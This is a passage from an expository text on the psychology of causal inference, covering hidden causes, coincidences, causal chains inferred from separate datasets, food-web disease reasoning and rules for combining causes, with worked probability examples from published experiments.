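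Beaton and Benton also gave the network an advantage over the children by training it for 200 to 1,000 rounds on events that each child saw only twice, which amounts to inflating the number of observations. With their learning rate of 0.05, two rounds would hardly have changed its predictions.

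## Inferring hidden causes from coincidences and incomplete records

A child at a blicket detector can see every candidate cause, because they are all blocks on a table, but Halley had to infer a comet that was out of sight for the decades between the three sightings. According to a Royal Society record from July 1696, quoted by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, he thought it "highly probable, not to say demonstrative" that the three were the same comet. He predicted that it would return in 1758.

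### Why a coincidence favours a common cause

Events are more likely to match if they share a cause than if they have separate causes, in which case they match only by luck. As an invented example, suppose astronomers could sort the paths of comets into 100 equally common types. Three sightings of one comet would always match, but three sightings of different comets would all match with probability 1/10,000, because the second and third would each have a 1 in 100 chance of matching the first.

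The dates are further evidence for a single comet, which should return at nearly regular intervals if its orbit is fixed. The gaps between the sightings were 76 and 75 years. If the comets were unrelated and the second gap was equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 100, it had a 3 in 100 chance of falling within a year of the first. Together, the paths and dates are about 330,000 times as probable with one comet as with three.

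Whether that is enough depends on the prior. Someone who knew Newton's physics, which allowed comets to move on ellipses, might have put the odds of a returning comet at 1 to 1,000 and ended at about 330 to 1 in favour. Someone who thought of comets as one-off events might have started at 1 to 10 million and ended at 1 to 30, impressed by the match but still not believing that it was a single comet.

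*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what we currently believe, but not strongly enough for us to accept it. For example, suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. After five heads in a row, the probability that a coin is two-headed is still only 3%, so the run is a coincidence. After ten it is 51%, and after twenty it is over 99.9%. On this account, fascination with coincidences, often cited as an example of irrationality, is useful because coincidences show where our beliefs about causes may be wrong.

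A strong coincidence can also leave a belief unchanged. If a traffic light changes just as a driver turns on the car radio, the driver may briefly feel responsible. The timing fits a causal link very well, but the driver knows that radios don't control traffic lights.

### Two balls that move together

Two events that keep happening together might share a hidden cause, or one might cause the other. Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring Hidden Causes*, tested whether people can tell which by combining observations with interventions. Two balls on sticks poked out of the top of a wooden box. One experimenter moved them from behind, out of sight, and a second sometimes pulled one ball up by hand. The students who took part had learned that when one ball can move another, it "almost always" does, and had seen this happen four times out of six.

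After each set of events, 48 students chose among pictures of possible mechanisms. In a later study, Kushnir, Gopnik and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Hidden Causal Structure*, gave 46 students no pictures and had them draw their own causal graphs, with an "h" for anything hidden. Each cell in the table gives the percentage who chose an answer in 2003 and then the percentage who drew it in 2010. (A separate group of 24 students gave the 2003 answers in the bottom row.)

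| Events | One shared hidden cause | Two separate hidden causes | One ball moves the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls move together four times; pulling either one, twice each, leaves the other still | 63, 59 | 35, 17 | 2, 4 |
| Balls move together once and alone four times; same pulls and results | 4, 28 | 96, 52 | 0, 0 |
| Pulling ball A six times moves ball B four times | 8, 7 | 21, 9 | 71, 72 |
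| Balls move together four times and alone four times, while the experimenter only points | 17, 39 | 79, 26 | 4, 7 |

The top and bottom rows contain the same movements, four together and four alone. They differ only in whether a hand caused the movements that happened alone, and this difference changed people's answers.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain these judgments with a causal theory that includes hidden causes. Its ontology has balls, which can pass on motion but not start it, and any number of hidden causes, which can start it. The theory generates 20 causal graphs for two balls. Under its plausible relations, links between balls are rare, and two moving balls are four times as likely to have separate hidden causes as to share one. In its functional form, nothing moves without a cause, a hidden cause becomes active on 36% of trials, and an active cause produces its effect 75% of the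 time.

If the balls share a hidden cause, they move together with probability 0.36 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.20. If their causes are separate, each ball moves with probability 0.27, so they move together with probability 0.27², or about 0.07. Each joint movement therefore favours a shared cause by a factor of 2.8, and four of them by a factor of about 60. A ball that moves alone favours separate causes by a factor of 2.9, but if it moves because someone pulled it, the movement favours neither graph. The pull cuts that ball off from its usual causes, and the other ball stays still with the same probability on either graph.

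With pulls, only the joint movements count as evidence, and the odds are about 15 to 1 for a shared cause. With pointing, the four solo movements count too, and the odds become roughly 5 to 1 for separate causes. The pulls also make it unlikely that one ball moves the other, since a link that works 75% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1 time in 16.

The predictions correlated at .96 with the 2003 choices. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had fitted three of the theory's five numbers to these choices, but the average correlation was still .80 when they picked the numbers at random within broad limits. The model's main error is in the top row, where it gives separate causes a probability of 5%, but about a third of the students chose them. Kushnir and colleagues suggest that this was the safe answer, since two separate causes could produce any pattern of movement.

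Students also thought of a hidden cause without pictures, but in a second experiment in 2010, where the training never showed a common cause, only 48% drew one for the events in the top row. Kushnir and colleagues repeated the result with an electronic device, and argue that the inference does not depend on knowing a particular kind of mechanism. Gopnik and colleagues found that most children who saw two balls move together five times, and saw that pulling either one left the other still, also explained the movements by something they could not see.

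### Cans that explode together

People can infer a hidden cause from a single event if they know how the visible objects affect each other. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe an experiment with simulated cans of an imaginary explosive, Nitro X. Participants learned that a can sometimes explodes by itself, and that its explosion can set off other cans after a delay that grows with distance. When the cans exploded one after another with suitable delays, over 95% of participants recognised a chain reaction. When several cans exploded at the same instant, none could have set off another, because the blast takes time to travel. Most people who saw two cans explode together thought the explosions were independent, but most who saw six inferred a hidden cause.

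The theory assigns cans to hidden causes by a rule that allows several cans to share a cause. When all the cans have exploded at the same instant, the rule can be written so that the second can has its own cause with probability 12/13, the third with probability 12/14, the fourth with 12/15, and so on. The number 12 combines how readily cans have separate causes with how likely a cause is to act at that exact moment, and would be larger if either were larger. For four cans, the probability that all the causes are separate is 12/13 × 12/14 × 12/15, or 0.63, which leaves a probability of 0.37 that at least two cans share a cause.

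| Cans exploding at once | Probability of a shared hidden cause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.66 |

Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the value 12 to fit people's answers, so the exact probabilities are weak evidence for the theory. The rise in probability as cans are added is better evidence, because it occurs whatever number is used. A constraint-based learner would not become more confident with more cans, since it finds only that a common cause is consistent with the pattern each time. It also cannot rule out that the cans set each other off, because it has no information about the delay.

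The formula makes a further prediction, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum had not tested. The longer the cans sit quietly before exploding together, the stronger the evidence for a shared cause, because separate causes would all have had to stay inactive until then. (Their paper states the prediction the other way round, but this does not follow from the formula.)

Timing can reveal a hidden cause even when events do not coincide exactly. If one dog always barks just after another, the earlier bark probably sets off the later one. If they bark within seconds of each other but in no fixed order, someone walking past may be setting off both. Adults who watch streams of events like these use the order and the delays, but often mistake a shared hidden cause for a loop in which each event triggers the other.

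### Clusters on a map

In the 1850s the physician John Snow found that cholera cases in Soho, London, clustered around Broad Street, where the source turned out to be an infected water pump. To study this kind of inference, Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed people maps of lemur colonies in Madagascar and asked how likely it was that something had influenced where the lemurs lived. Their theory allows at most one hidden cause. If there is one, each colony either belongs to a bell-shaped cluster around it or is equally likely to be anywhere on the map. Nobody knows how many colonies the cause attracts or how tightly they cluster around it, so the calculation averages over the possibilities, as causal support averages over causal strengths.

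The maps showed between 20 and 200 colonies, and the likelihood ratio for a hidden cause had a rank-order correlation of .93 with people's ratings. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then showed 255 people only three to 12 points and told them that the points were cases of a rare disease. People still responded to clusters, even when just two of three cases were close together, but the correlation fell to .80.

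Reported cancer clusters often turn out to be false alarms. Suppose that a local cause would certainly produce a cluster of a given size, and that chance produces one in a town in a thousand. Across 3,000 towns with no local cause, about three will have such a cluster, and those are the towns that make the news. If one town in 100,000 has a local cause, a cluster raises the probability of a local cause there only to about 1%. The map experiments do not show whether people would take this low prior probability into account, because they compared ratings with the likelihood ratio, which measures only the evidence from the map.

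### Distance and delay

In Michotte's launching displays, a gap in space or time between the two objects weakens the impression that one moved the other. Psychologists usually attribute this to an automatic perceptual response to closeness. When Shultz set closeness against covariation, children also relied mostly on closeness, using covariation only when closeness gave little guidance.

A different experiment, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths take from the psychologist John Anderson, suggests that adults, at least, consider more than closeness. People saw a heavy block fall onto a long beam. Some time later, a trapdoor at one end of the beam opened and a ball flew out. They knew the block might have jarred a latch loose, and rated how likely it was to have opened the door. Ratings generally fell as the delay or the block's distance from the door increased. At short delays, people rated a nearby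 block as a more likely cause than a distant one, but at long delays this difference disappeared and even reversed.

Anderson had proposed that the probability of the events, if the block caused them, shrinks with distance X and delay T as e^(−aX) × e^(−bT), where a and b are constants. Moving the block closer then multiplies the probability by the same factor whatever the delay, so a nearby block always has the advantage and the formula can never produce the reversal.

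Tenenbaum and Griffiths instead assumed that the block makes the door vibrate, more strongly if it lands closer, and that the door opens when a random jolt is large enough. So if a nearby block opens the door, it should do so quickly. Suppose that in each second a near block has a 50% chance of opening a door that is still shut, and a far block has a 10% chance.

| Second in which the door opens | Probability with the near block | Probability with the far block |
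|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.07 |

After a long wait, the far block is the more likely cause. The two models have the same number of adjustable constants, and only the vibration model reproduces this reversal. However, Tenenbaum and Griffiths knew about the reversal when they built that model, and they accept that other formulas could fit the data. The results are strong evidence that people don't simply respond to closeness, but much weaker evidence that they reason with this particular physics. In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues apply this approach to physical understanding more broadly. They argue that people consider a range of possible outcomes, and so can tell when a ball almost knocked another into a goal.

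### Causes missing from the records

People often know that another cause exists but have no record of when it was present. Every calculation with the noisy-OR involves such a background cause. Hagmayer and Waldmann (2007), in *Inferences about unobserved causes in human contingency learning*, asked what people assume about it. If nothing else can produce the effect, the records impose one constraint:

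P(effect without the visible cause) = P(hidden cause present without the visible cause) × strength of the hidden cause

If the effect occurs in 30% of cases without the visible cause, the hidden cause might always be present and produce the effect 30% of the time, or it might be present in 30% of those cases and always produce the effect. We can't tell which from the records, but the hidden cause must be present in at least 30% of those cases and produce the effect at least 30% of the time when it is present.

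In one experiment, 36 students learned about a microbe that discolours flowers and heard that a second, unobservable microbe might do the same. Some of them guessed for each flower whether the second microbe was present. When the first microbe was absent, they said yes for at least 92% of discoloured flowers and at most 7% of healthy ones. Their final ratings also nearly satisfied the constraint that the hidden microbe's frequency times its strength should equal the rate of discoloration. The products of their estimates for three species of plant were 0.14, 0.26 and 0.43, and the true rates were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Students who had not made these guesses were much less accurate for the third species, with products of 0.24 or below.

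Causal power also assumes no confounding, which here means that the hidden cause is equally common with and without the visible one. Hagmayer and Waldmann tested whether people assume this, using 60 students who played pirate captains. Each fired at a fortress on 30 of 60 occasions, and a second ship, out of sight, might also have been firing. The students decided when to fire without knowing what the other ship was doing, so the two ships' shots should have been unrelated. But when the students guessed each time whether the other ship had fired, they mostly placed its shots on occasions when they had not fired.

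One fortress exploded 67% of the time when the student held fire. If the ships fired independently, the other ship must have fired at least 67% of the time overall, and at least 74% of the time when the student fired and the fortress exploded. The students guessed 41% for those occasions. Hagmayer and Waldmann suggest that people are reluctant to assume a second cause when one is enough. The students' judgments of the whole sequence did not show this bias. Their final estimates of how often the other ship had fired implied that the ships fired almost independently, and they rated their own guns between 61 and 71 out of 100, while the guns' causal power was always 0.7.

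People sometimes want to judge a cause whose records are missing. Luhmann and Ahn (2003), in *Evaluating the Causal Role of Unobserved Variables*, showed 20 people records of a light and a button, and told them that the records for another button had been lost. The light came on in all ten trials with the visible button and in ten of the 20 without it. ΔP for the other button could have been anything from −0.5 to 1, depending on the lost records. Participants could answer that no judgment was possible, but none did. When the records of two buttons were missing, 45% declined to judge them, and 65% declined when three were missing.

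In a second experiment, only the two buttons could turn on the light, and people rated the unrecorded button higher when the light had come on without the visible one. They were as confident in these ratings as in those for the visible button. Some of that confidence is reasonable, because a light that comes on without the visible button proves that the other button works. But it doesn't show how reliably the other button works. If the light comes on in half the trials without the visible button, the other button might work every time it is pressed or only half the time.

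### When a hidden cause explains too much

People can keep a causal belief despite contrary evidence by inferring a hidden cause. In *Causal inference when observed and unobserved causes interact*, people saw a cause and effect go together for a period, then saw the relation reverse. They inferred that something unseen had changed and altered the cause's effect, rather than that the cause had no influence.

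Whether inferring a hidden cause is justified depends on how freely that cause can change. Suppose that a light matches the position of a switch for ten trials and does the opposite for the next ten. If the switch does nothing and the light is random, this exact sequence has a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A hidden factor that reverses the switch, and is equally likely to be on or off in every trial, gives the sequence the same probability, so the data provide no reason to believe in it. If the hidden factor changes exactly once, only 38 sequences are possible (19 places for the change and two starting states), so the probability is 1/38, nearly 28,000 times higher. People in these experiments inferred hidden causes when they could assume that those causes were fairly stable.

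A hidden cause is justified when it raises the probability of the events enough to outweigh its own low prior probability, and when it restricts what can happen next. For example, Halley's comet was predicted to return in 1758 and could have failed to appear, and a local cause of cancer should go on producing cases near the same place. The same test applies to researchers, who can excuse any judgment that violates the Markov condition by supposing that the participant had a hidden link in mind.

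## Linking events that were never observed together

Luhmann and Ahn's participants judged a button whose records were lost, but even complete records can lack the comparison that matters. Ahn and Dennis (2000), in *Induction of causal chains*, give an everyday example. Someone notices that people who eat a lot of fat develop high cholesterol, and that other people with high cholesterol die of heart attacks, but doesn't know what the second group ate. The observer would naturally conclude that fatty food leads to heart attacks, despite never having observed both the diet and the heart attack in the same person.

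In the general case, one dataset covers variables A and B, another covers B and C, and none covers both A and C. Such datasets have overlapping variable sets because they share B.

### What the two records imply about the missing pair

Suppose one agronomist records which plots received a fertiliser (A) and which had a high level of some chemical in the soil (B). Another records the chemical and whether the plants bloomed (C). A, B and C are each true of half the plots. The chemical is high in 80% of fertilised plots, and plants bloom in 90% of plots where it is high. For every 100 plots, the two records give these counts.

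| | High chemical | Low chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilised | 40 | 10 |
| Not fertilised | 10 | 40 |
| Plants bloom | 45 | 5 |
| Plants do not bloom | 5 | 45 |

The usual conclusion, that fertiliser makes blooming more likely, depends on three premises:

1. A makes B more probable, and B makes C more probable.
2. B screens A off from C, meaning that once we know whether B occurred, A gives no further information about C.
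3. Both records come from the same kind of case, so both links hold in the same plots.

If A causes B, B causes C and there is no other route from A to C, the Markov condition guarantees the screening off. The two links then combine:

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The same sum for unfertilised plots gives 0.26, so ΔP for fertiliser and blooming is 0.48, the product of the ΔPs of the two links, 0.6 and 0.8. This rule holds for any chain of this kind, so the connection between its ends is always weaker than either link unless a link is perfect.

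The records limit the possible values of P(C | A) even without the screening-off premise. Of the 50 plots with a high level, 40 are fertilised and 45 bloom, so between 35 and 40 of the fertilised plots bloom. Of the 50 with a low level, 10 are fertilised and 5 bloom, so at most 5 of the fertilised plots bloom. Altogether, between 35 and 45 of the 50 fertilised plots bloom, so P(C | A) is between 0.70 and 0.90.

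This range rules out some causal explanations. For example, if flowers released the chemical, so that fertiliser and blooming were independent causes of a high level, only 25 of the 50 fertilised plots would bloom, but the records imply that at least 35 did.

If the links are weaker, both 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.9, the same counting allows P(C | A) to be anything from 0.20 to 1. The chain gives 0.52 and independent causes give 0.50, so the answer depends on which structure the learner assumes. When all three events have probability one half, the range is from |x + y − 1| to 1 − |x − y|, where x and y are the two links. If both links are at least one half, the learner can rule out independence between A and C from the records alone only if x + y is greater than 1.5.

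### Which graphs remain possible

If we leave hidden causes aside, 16 of the 25 possible graphs on three variables make A and B dependent and B and C dependent. The table sorts these 16 graphs by the value of P(C | A) they imply.

| Causal structure | Graphs | Links 0.8 and 0.9 | Both links 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B lies between A and C, in a chain or as their common cause | 3 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A and C are independent causes of B | 1 | impossible | 0.50 |
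| C lies between A and B, in a chain or as their common cause | 3 | 0.875 | 1 |
| A lies between B and C, in a chain or as their common cause | 3 | impossible | 1 |
| Arrows join all three pairs | 6 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 1 |

A person who knows something about farming can discard most of these graphs at once. Blooming does not cause anyone to have spread fertiliser earlier, and if the chemical rises before the plants bloom, blooming does not cause that either. This leaves three graphs: the chain, a graph in which fertiliser separately raises the chemical and makes plants bloom, and the chain with an extra arrow from fertiliser to blooming. Strong links rule out the second graph, because the chemical and blooming are more closely related than it allows.

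Danks (2005), in *Scientific coherence and the fusion of experimental results*, gave general rules for using causal models learned in separate experiments to narrow down the possible models of all the variables. With these rules, researchers can sometimes conclude that two variables have no causal connection even though nobody has measured them together. Suppose one study shows that smoking stains people's fingers, and another shows that stained fingers are equally common among left-handed and right-handed people. If left-handers smoked more, they would have more stained fingers. So smoking and handedness are unconnected, unless handedness also affects staining by some other route that happens to cancel the difference exactly.

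*Integrating locally learned causal structures with overlapping variables* (Tillman, Danks and Glymour, 2008) turned such reasoning into a general procedure. It begins with a graph that joins every pair of variables, then removes each connection that any data set rules out and copies the arrowheads already known. Next, for each pair that was independent in some data set, it finds the routes that could still make the two variables dependent and tries every minimal way of blocking those routes. It keeps the graphs that are consistent with every data set, then checks whether any further connections could be missing. Tillman and colleagues proved that, given correct graphs for the separate data sets, this procedure finds every consistent graph and no others. The graphs also allow for hidden common causes.

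They tested it on 100 random graphs with four variables, splitting each graph's variables into two overlapping sets. It made slightly more errors than standard methods given all four variables together. A rival method, which repeatedly estimates the missing values and learns from those estimates, joined almost every pair of variables even with large samples.

The procedure uses only facts about independence, so it would keep the graph in which fertiliser and blooming are independent causes of the chemical, even though the links are strong enough to rule it out. As Tillman and Spirtes (2011) point out, it also assumes that the data sets agree, and small samples can disagree by chance. Independence tests also cannot choose between Markov equivalent graphs. *Integrating overlapping datasets using bivariate causal discovery* (2019) tries to address this limit by adding methods that look for the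 direction of causation between two variables.

No method can recover everything that the separate data sets leave out. In *The Problem of Piecemeal Induction*, Mayo-Wilson imagines that smoking causes lung cancer in two ways, by building up tar and by reducing the lungs' oxygen supply. Finding out whether smoking also causes cancer directly requires comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same levels of tar and oxygen, so all four variables must be measured in the same people. Studies of any three variables cannot answer this question, however many there are and however large or accurate they are. Mayo-Wilson proved that for any set of variables, there are two causal graphs with different arrows that only a study of the whole set can tell apart.

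With three variables, these are the chain and the chain with an extra arrow. A learner with only the two separate records must use prior knowledge to choose between them. If each possible arrow has prior probability 0.3, the odds favor the plain chain 7 to 3. The theorem may matter less in practice than it seems to, because it shows that such pairs always exist but doesn't show that they are common.

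### Learning a chain link by link

Ahn and Dennis tested what people do in this situation by showing 39 students 40 plots of land, with animations of a fertiliser being sprayed, a chemical rising in the soil and a plant blooming. Twenty plots gave information only about the fertiliser and the chemical, and the other 20 only about the chemical and the plant. Both links were weak, because the second event occurred in 6 of 10 plots with the first event and in 4 of 10 without it. The students knew that they would never see the fertiliser and the plant together. They rated how strongly the fertiliser caused the plant to bloom, from −100 to 100, or answered that the evidence did not allow an estimate.

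Each student did this twice with different names for the materials, once with most of the supporting evidence early and once with most of it late. Only one student declined to answer both times. The average rating was 32.5 when the supporting evidence came early and 5.8 when it came late.

Ahn and Dennis call the inference unwarranted, since the unseen ΔP could be −0.2, 0 or 1 without changing either set of plots. It could even be −0.6. But this shows only that the students needed another assumption, and the cover story gave them a reason to assume a chain. For a chain with these links, ΔP is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 on the rating scale, which is close to the average rating when the supporting evidence came last.

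The 32.5 is the real error. In the supportive opening block, 20 of the 24 trials fitted the links. If the links had stayed that strong, the chain would have given about 44. Students seem to have judged each link early, adjusted those judgments too little, and then combined them.

In *Human judgments of positive and negative causal chains*, Baetu and Baker (2009) ran three experiments in which the links from A to B and from B to C could be positive, negative or zero. Participants never saw A and C together. Their ratings of the relation between A and C were a multiplicative function of the two links, as expected for a causal chain. Under this rule, if A prevents B and B prevents C, then A should make C more likely.

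Baetu and Baker show that a simple network, which links events and adjusts the links according to its prediction errors, gives the same results, so they do not take these results as proof that people reason with causal graphs. In such a network, A activates B, and B activates C. They use the same idea to explain sensory preconditioning in animals. An animal that has experienced a light and a tone together, and later learns that the tone comes before a shock, will also fear the light.

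Experiments with rats have tried to separate causal reasoning from association. Aaron Blaisdell and Michael Waldmann discuss human and animal learning together in *Rational Rats* (2011). In 2006, they and their colleagues reported that rats learned, in separate sessions, that a light came before a tone and that the same light came before food. The rats searched for food when they heard the tone, but searched less if they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever. A reasoner who believed that the light caused both the tone and the food would do the same. Critics replied that a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to search for food.

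Human judgments also depend on causal structure in a way that association alone does not explain. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) changed the causal story relating three variables while keeping their statistical relations the same. People judged an event more probable when a chain linked it to the evidence than when the two shared a common cause. They also judged it more probable when the evidence was its cause than when the evidence was its effect. The Bayesian account does not explain this either, because Markov equivalent graphs with the same statistics imply the same probability.

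### Diseases in a food web

People can also link events they have no data about, if they know how things of that kind affect each other. If rabbits eat carrots and foxes eat rabbits, a bacterium on the carrots might reach the foxes. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2008), in *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties*, modelled this inference with a causal theory. Each species catches a disease from outside the food web with probability 0.1, and infected prey pass it to each of their predators with probability 0.5. These causes combine as a noisy-OR, meaning that each can infect the species independently of the others.

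For a simple chain of carrots, rabbits and foxes, the theory gives these probabilities:

- If carrots have the disease, rabbits have it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.
- If rabbits have it, carrots have it with probability (0.1 × 0.55)/0.145, or about 0.38, since the rabbits may have caught it elsewhere. (The 0.145 is the overall probability that rabbits have it.)
- If carrots have it, foxes have it with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.35.

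The theory therefore predicts that people will generalise a disease more readily from prey to predator than from predator to prey, and less readily between species further apart in the food web. The difference between the two directions grows when a predator eats several species, because each is then less likely to be the source of its infection. If a predator is infected, the probability that a given prey species is also infected is 0.38 when the predator eats only that species and 0.26 when it eats three.

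Shafto and colleagues first asked 14 people about familiar food chains. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), the average rating for diseases was 5.09 from prey to predator, 4.42 from predator to prey, and 2.71 across two steps up the chain. For an enzyme involved in reproduction, direction made no difference to the ratings.

They then taught 20 people two imaginary food webs, each with seven animals that had names like "Animal A". A card for each animal listed what it ate and what ate it. Participants never saw a diagram, so they had to put the web together from the cards. They then judged, for every pair of animals, how likely one was to have a disease if the other had it. Judgments followed the predicted pattern for both direction and distance, and they correlated with the theory's predictions at .74 for one web and .92 for the other. Shafto and colleagues had chosen the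 two probabilities, 0.1 and 0.5, to fit these judgments, but other values also worked well, and the best-fitting ones are plausible for a disease that spreads mainly through food.

In a third experiment, Shafto and colleagues gave the animals real names and told participants which species were related. One group of 21 people judged diseases and another group of 21 judged genes. The researchers compared the disease theory, with its two numbers unchanged, with a theory in which closely related species tend to share properties. Each cell in the table gives the correlations for the two webs.

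| Theory | Judgments about diseases | Judgments about genes |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission through food | .84, .81 | .33, −.10 |
| Shared ancestry | .27, .12 | .91, .90 |

The two groups had the same information about the animals, so the difference must come from what they believed about diseases and genes. Similarity alone can't explain the judgments about diseases, because a rabbit is about as similar to a fox as a fox is to a rabbit. Memory for past cases can't easily explain them either, since nobody had seen a disease spread among animals A to G. Shafto and colleagues imagine a scientist who has recorded how a thousand diseases were distributed on one island. With only those records, the scientist couldn't predict how diseases would be distributed if the animals changed their diets, but someone who knew that predators catch diseases from prey could do so by redrawing the food web.

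The evidence that people combine probabilities as the theory does is weaker. Someone who only counted the steps between two animals, and gave lower ratings for each extra step and for going down the web, would also show the two main effects. The theory predicts the finer differences well in one web (.92) but less well in the other (.74).

### When the inference fails

If A also affects C directly, assuming a plain chain can be misleading. Suppose the fertiliser raises the chemical but also scorches the buds. If both links are 0.6, as few as 20% of fertilised plots might bloom, even though the two records would be unchanged. With links of 0.8 and 0.9, scorching could lower the figure only from 74% to 70%, the lowest value consistent with the records.

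Even that guarantee fails if the records come from different populations. If one agronomist worked on clay and the other on sand, the chemical may make no difference to plants on clay, and no one could tell this from either record.

The middle event may also come in several kinds. A low barometer reading looks the same whether a hand or the air pressure moved the needle, but it is a sign of a storm only if the air pressure moved it. The same could be true of cholesterol if the kind people get from food were less dangerous than the kind they inherit.

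Von Sydow, Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *A Transitivity Heuristic of Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, built this problem into an experiment about 40 microbes. Each microbe passed through three stages and could produce one substance at each, which we can call alpha, beta and gamma. Three quarters of the microbes with alpha later produced beta, and three quarters of those with beta later produced gamma. But microbes with alpha were no more likely than others to produce gamma. These figures determine how many microbes fall into each category.

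| Earlier stages | Gamma | No gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | 10 | 5 |
| Beta but not alpha | 5 | 0 |
| Alpha but not beta | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |

Beta does not screen alpha off from gamma here. All five microbes with beta but not alpha produced gamma, but only ten of the 15 with both did. The experimenters chose the most extreme case, since 0.5 is the lowest P(gamma | alpha) that two links of 0.75 allow.

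Participants saw pictures of the same microbes sorted by substance at each stage. One group judged the links and then the relation between alpha and gamma. A control group saw only the first and last stages. On a scale from −100 to 100, the correct answer for alpha and gamma was 0, whereas a chain would give 25.

| Pictures available | Judgment after seeing all three stages | Judgment after seeing the first and last only |
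|---|---|---|
| Two stages at a time, none during the final judgment | 25 | −12 |
| All three together, none during the final judgment | 26 | −10 |
| All three, including during the final judgment | 17 | −9 |

Even when they had the evidence, people gave an answer closer to the one the chain implied. *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains* (von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder, 2016) reports later experiments in which both the chain and the observed data influenced such judgments.

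It is less clear that the participants were irrational, because forty microbes are weak evidence against a chain. If the probabilities can take any value, these data favour adding an arrow from alpha to gamma by a factor of only about 1.3, because the most informative categories contain five microbes each. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 for the plain chain, and took the question to be about microbes in general, would answer about 16. If the question was about the 40 microbes in the pictures, the answer is 0 and requires no inference.

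Small samples can't explain a later result, from Hebbelmann and von Sydow's (2014) *Betting on Transitivity in an Economic Setting*, which showed 84 people nearly 200 trials. Each trial described a company that did or did not buy shares in another, then rose or fell on a performance index, received a good or bad review, and finally gained or lost market value. Each event made the next more likely, with a ΔP of 0.5, but overall, companies that bought shares were less likely to gain value, with a ΔP of −0.5. If the events had formed a chain, the overall ΔP would have been 0.125. All participants saw the same companies but were told which relations to attend to. At the end, they divided 100 cents between a new company gaining and losing market value.

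| Relations participants attended to | Rating of share buying and market value (−100 to 100) | Cents on the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring events only | 36 | 32 |
| Neighbouring events, and first with last | 5 | 52 |
| First with last only | −28 | 67 |

People who attended only to neighbouring events may have missed the relation between the first and the last, so their ratings show how readily people fill in a missing relation by linking the ones they noticed. The middle group had watched for the negative relation and still rated it close to zero.

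In a second experiment with 94 people, Hebbelmann and von Sydow made the first link negative for half the participants, so that a general belief in the benefits of buying shares could not produce the effect. Participants also placed bets throughout and learned the outcomes. The middle group bet on the first and last events three times, but at the end put only 53 of 100 points on the more likely outcome, compared with 79 in the group that had attended only to those two events.

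## Predicting combinations of causes never seen together

The two agronomists' records limited the possible relation between fertiliser and blooming, because both covered the chemical in the soil. Records of two separate causes of the same effect, each observed without the other, don't limit how often the effect could occur when both causes are present. Suppose one medicine gives 50% of patients a headache, another gives 60% of patients one, patients who take neither never get one, and nobody has yet taken both. Any proportion of patients who take both, from none to all, could get a headache without contradicting the records.

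A prediction therefore requires a functional form, and different forms give very different answers.

| Rule | Probability of the effect with both causes |
|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| The stronger cause decides | 0.6 |
| Averaging | (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 |
| AND: the effect needs both causes | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

Averaging would suit a pill containing half a dose of each medicine. The AND rule describes a machine that runs only if both its parts work, which they do with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. Such a machine would never run on one part, so if each cause has produced the effect alone, the AND rule is wrong. But if both causes always fail alone, the noisy-OR predicts that the pair will fail too, whereas an AND machine might run every time. People can learn from examples that a machine needs two causes, but without examples they have to guess whether it does.

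When an effect comes in amounts, the obvious rule is to add the effects of the separate causes. *Privileged (Default) Causal Cognition*, a mathematical analysis, connects adding to the noisy-OR in one formula, x + y − xy/U, where x and y are the effects of the two causes alone and U is the highest value the effect can reach. If U is 1, the formula is the noisy-OR. If U is very large, the last term almost vanishes and the effects add. The formula follows from a few conditions, one of which is that changing the strength of any cause must change the effect unless the effect is already at its maximum. This excludes taking the larger of the two effects, because a small change to the weaker cause would then make no difference. The formula is proved to be unique only among rules that are finite polynomials, and its uniqueness more generally is a conjecture.

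### Taste and strength

People do not always add amounts. Waldmann (2007), in *Combining Versus Analyzing Multiple Causes*, told 96 students about two coloured liquids, both new drugs. One raised animals' heart rate by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 12, and the other raised it by 7. The students then predicted the heart rate of animals that drank a whole container of the two liquids mixed. Some had read that better-tasting drugs made the animals' hearts beat faster, and others that drugs that excited the body more strongly did.

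Averaging gives 5 and adding gives 10. The mean prediction was 5.46 when taste mattered and 7.58 when strength did. Most students in the taste group averaged, and adding was the most common strategy in the strength group. (Waldmann counted every prediction above 7 as adding, so the term covers anyone who expected the mixture to do more than the stronger drug. With a maximum of 12, the formula above gives 8.25.)

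The students knew nothing about these drugs, but they knew how liquids mix. Volumes add up, whereas mixing light blue and dark blue liquid gives a shade in between, and taste seems to work like colour. But other students read that the taste or strength came from a dissolved substance called corium, and that more milligrams of it made a drug taste better or act more strongly. Their mean predictions were higher (6.63 for taste and 8.42 for strength), apparently because people add milligrams.

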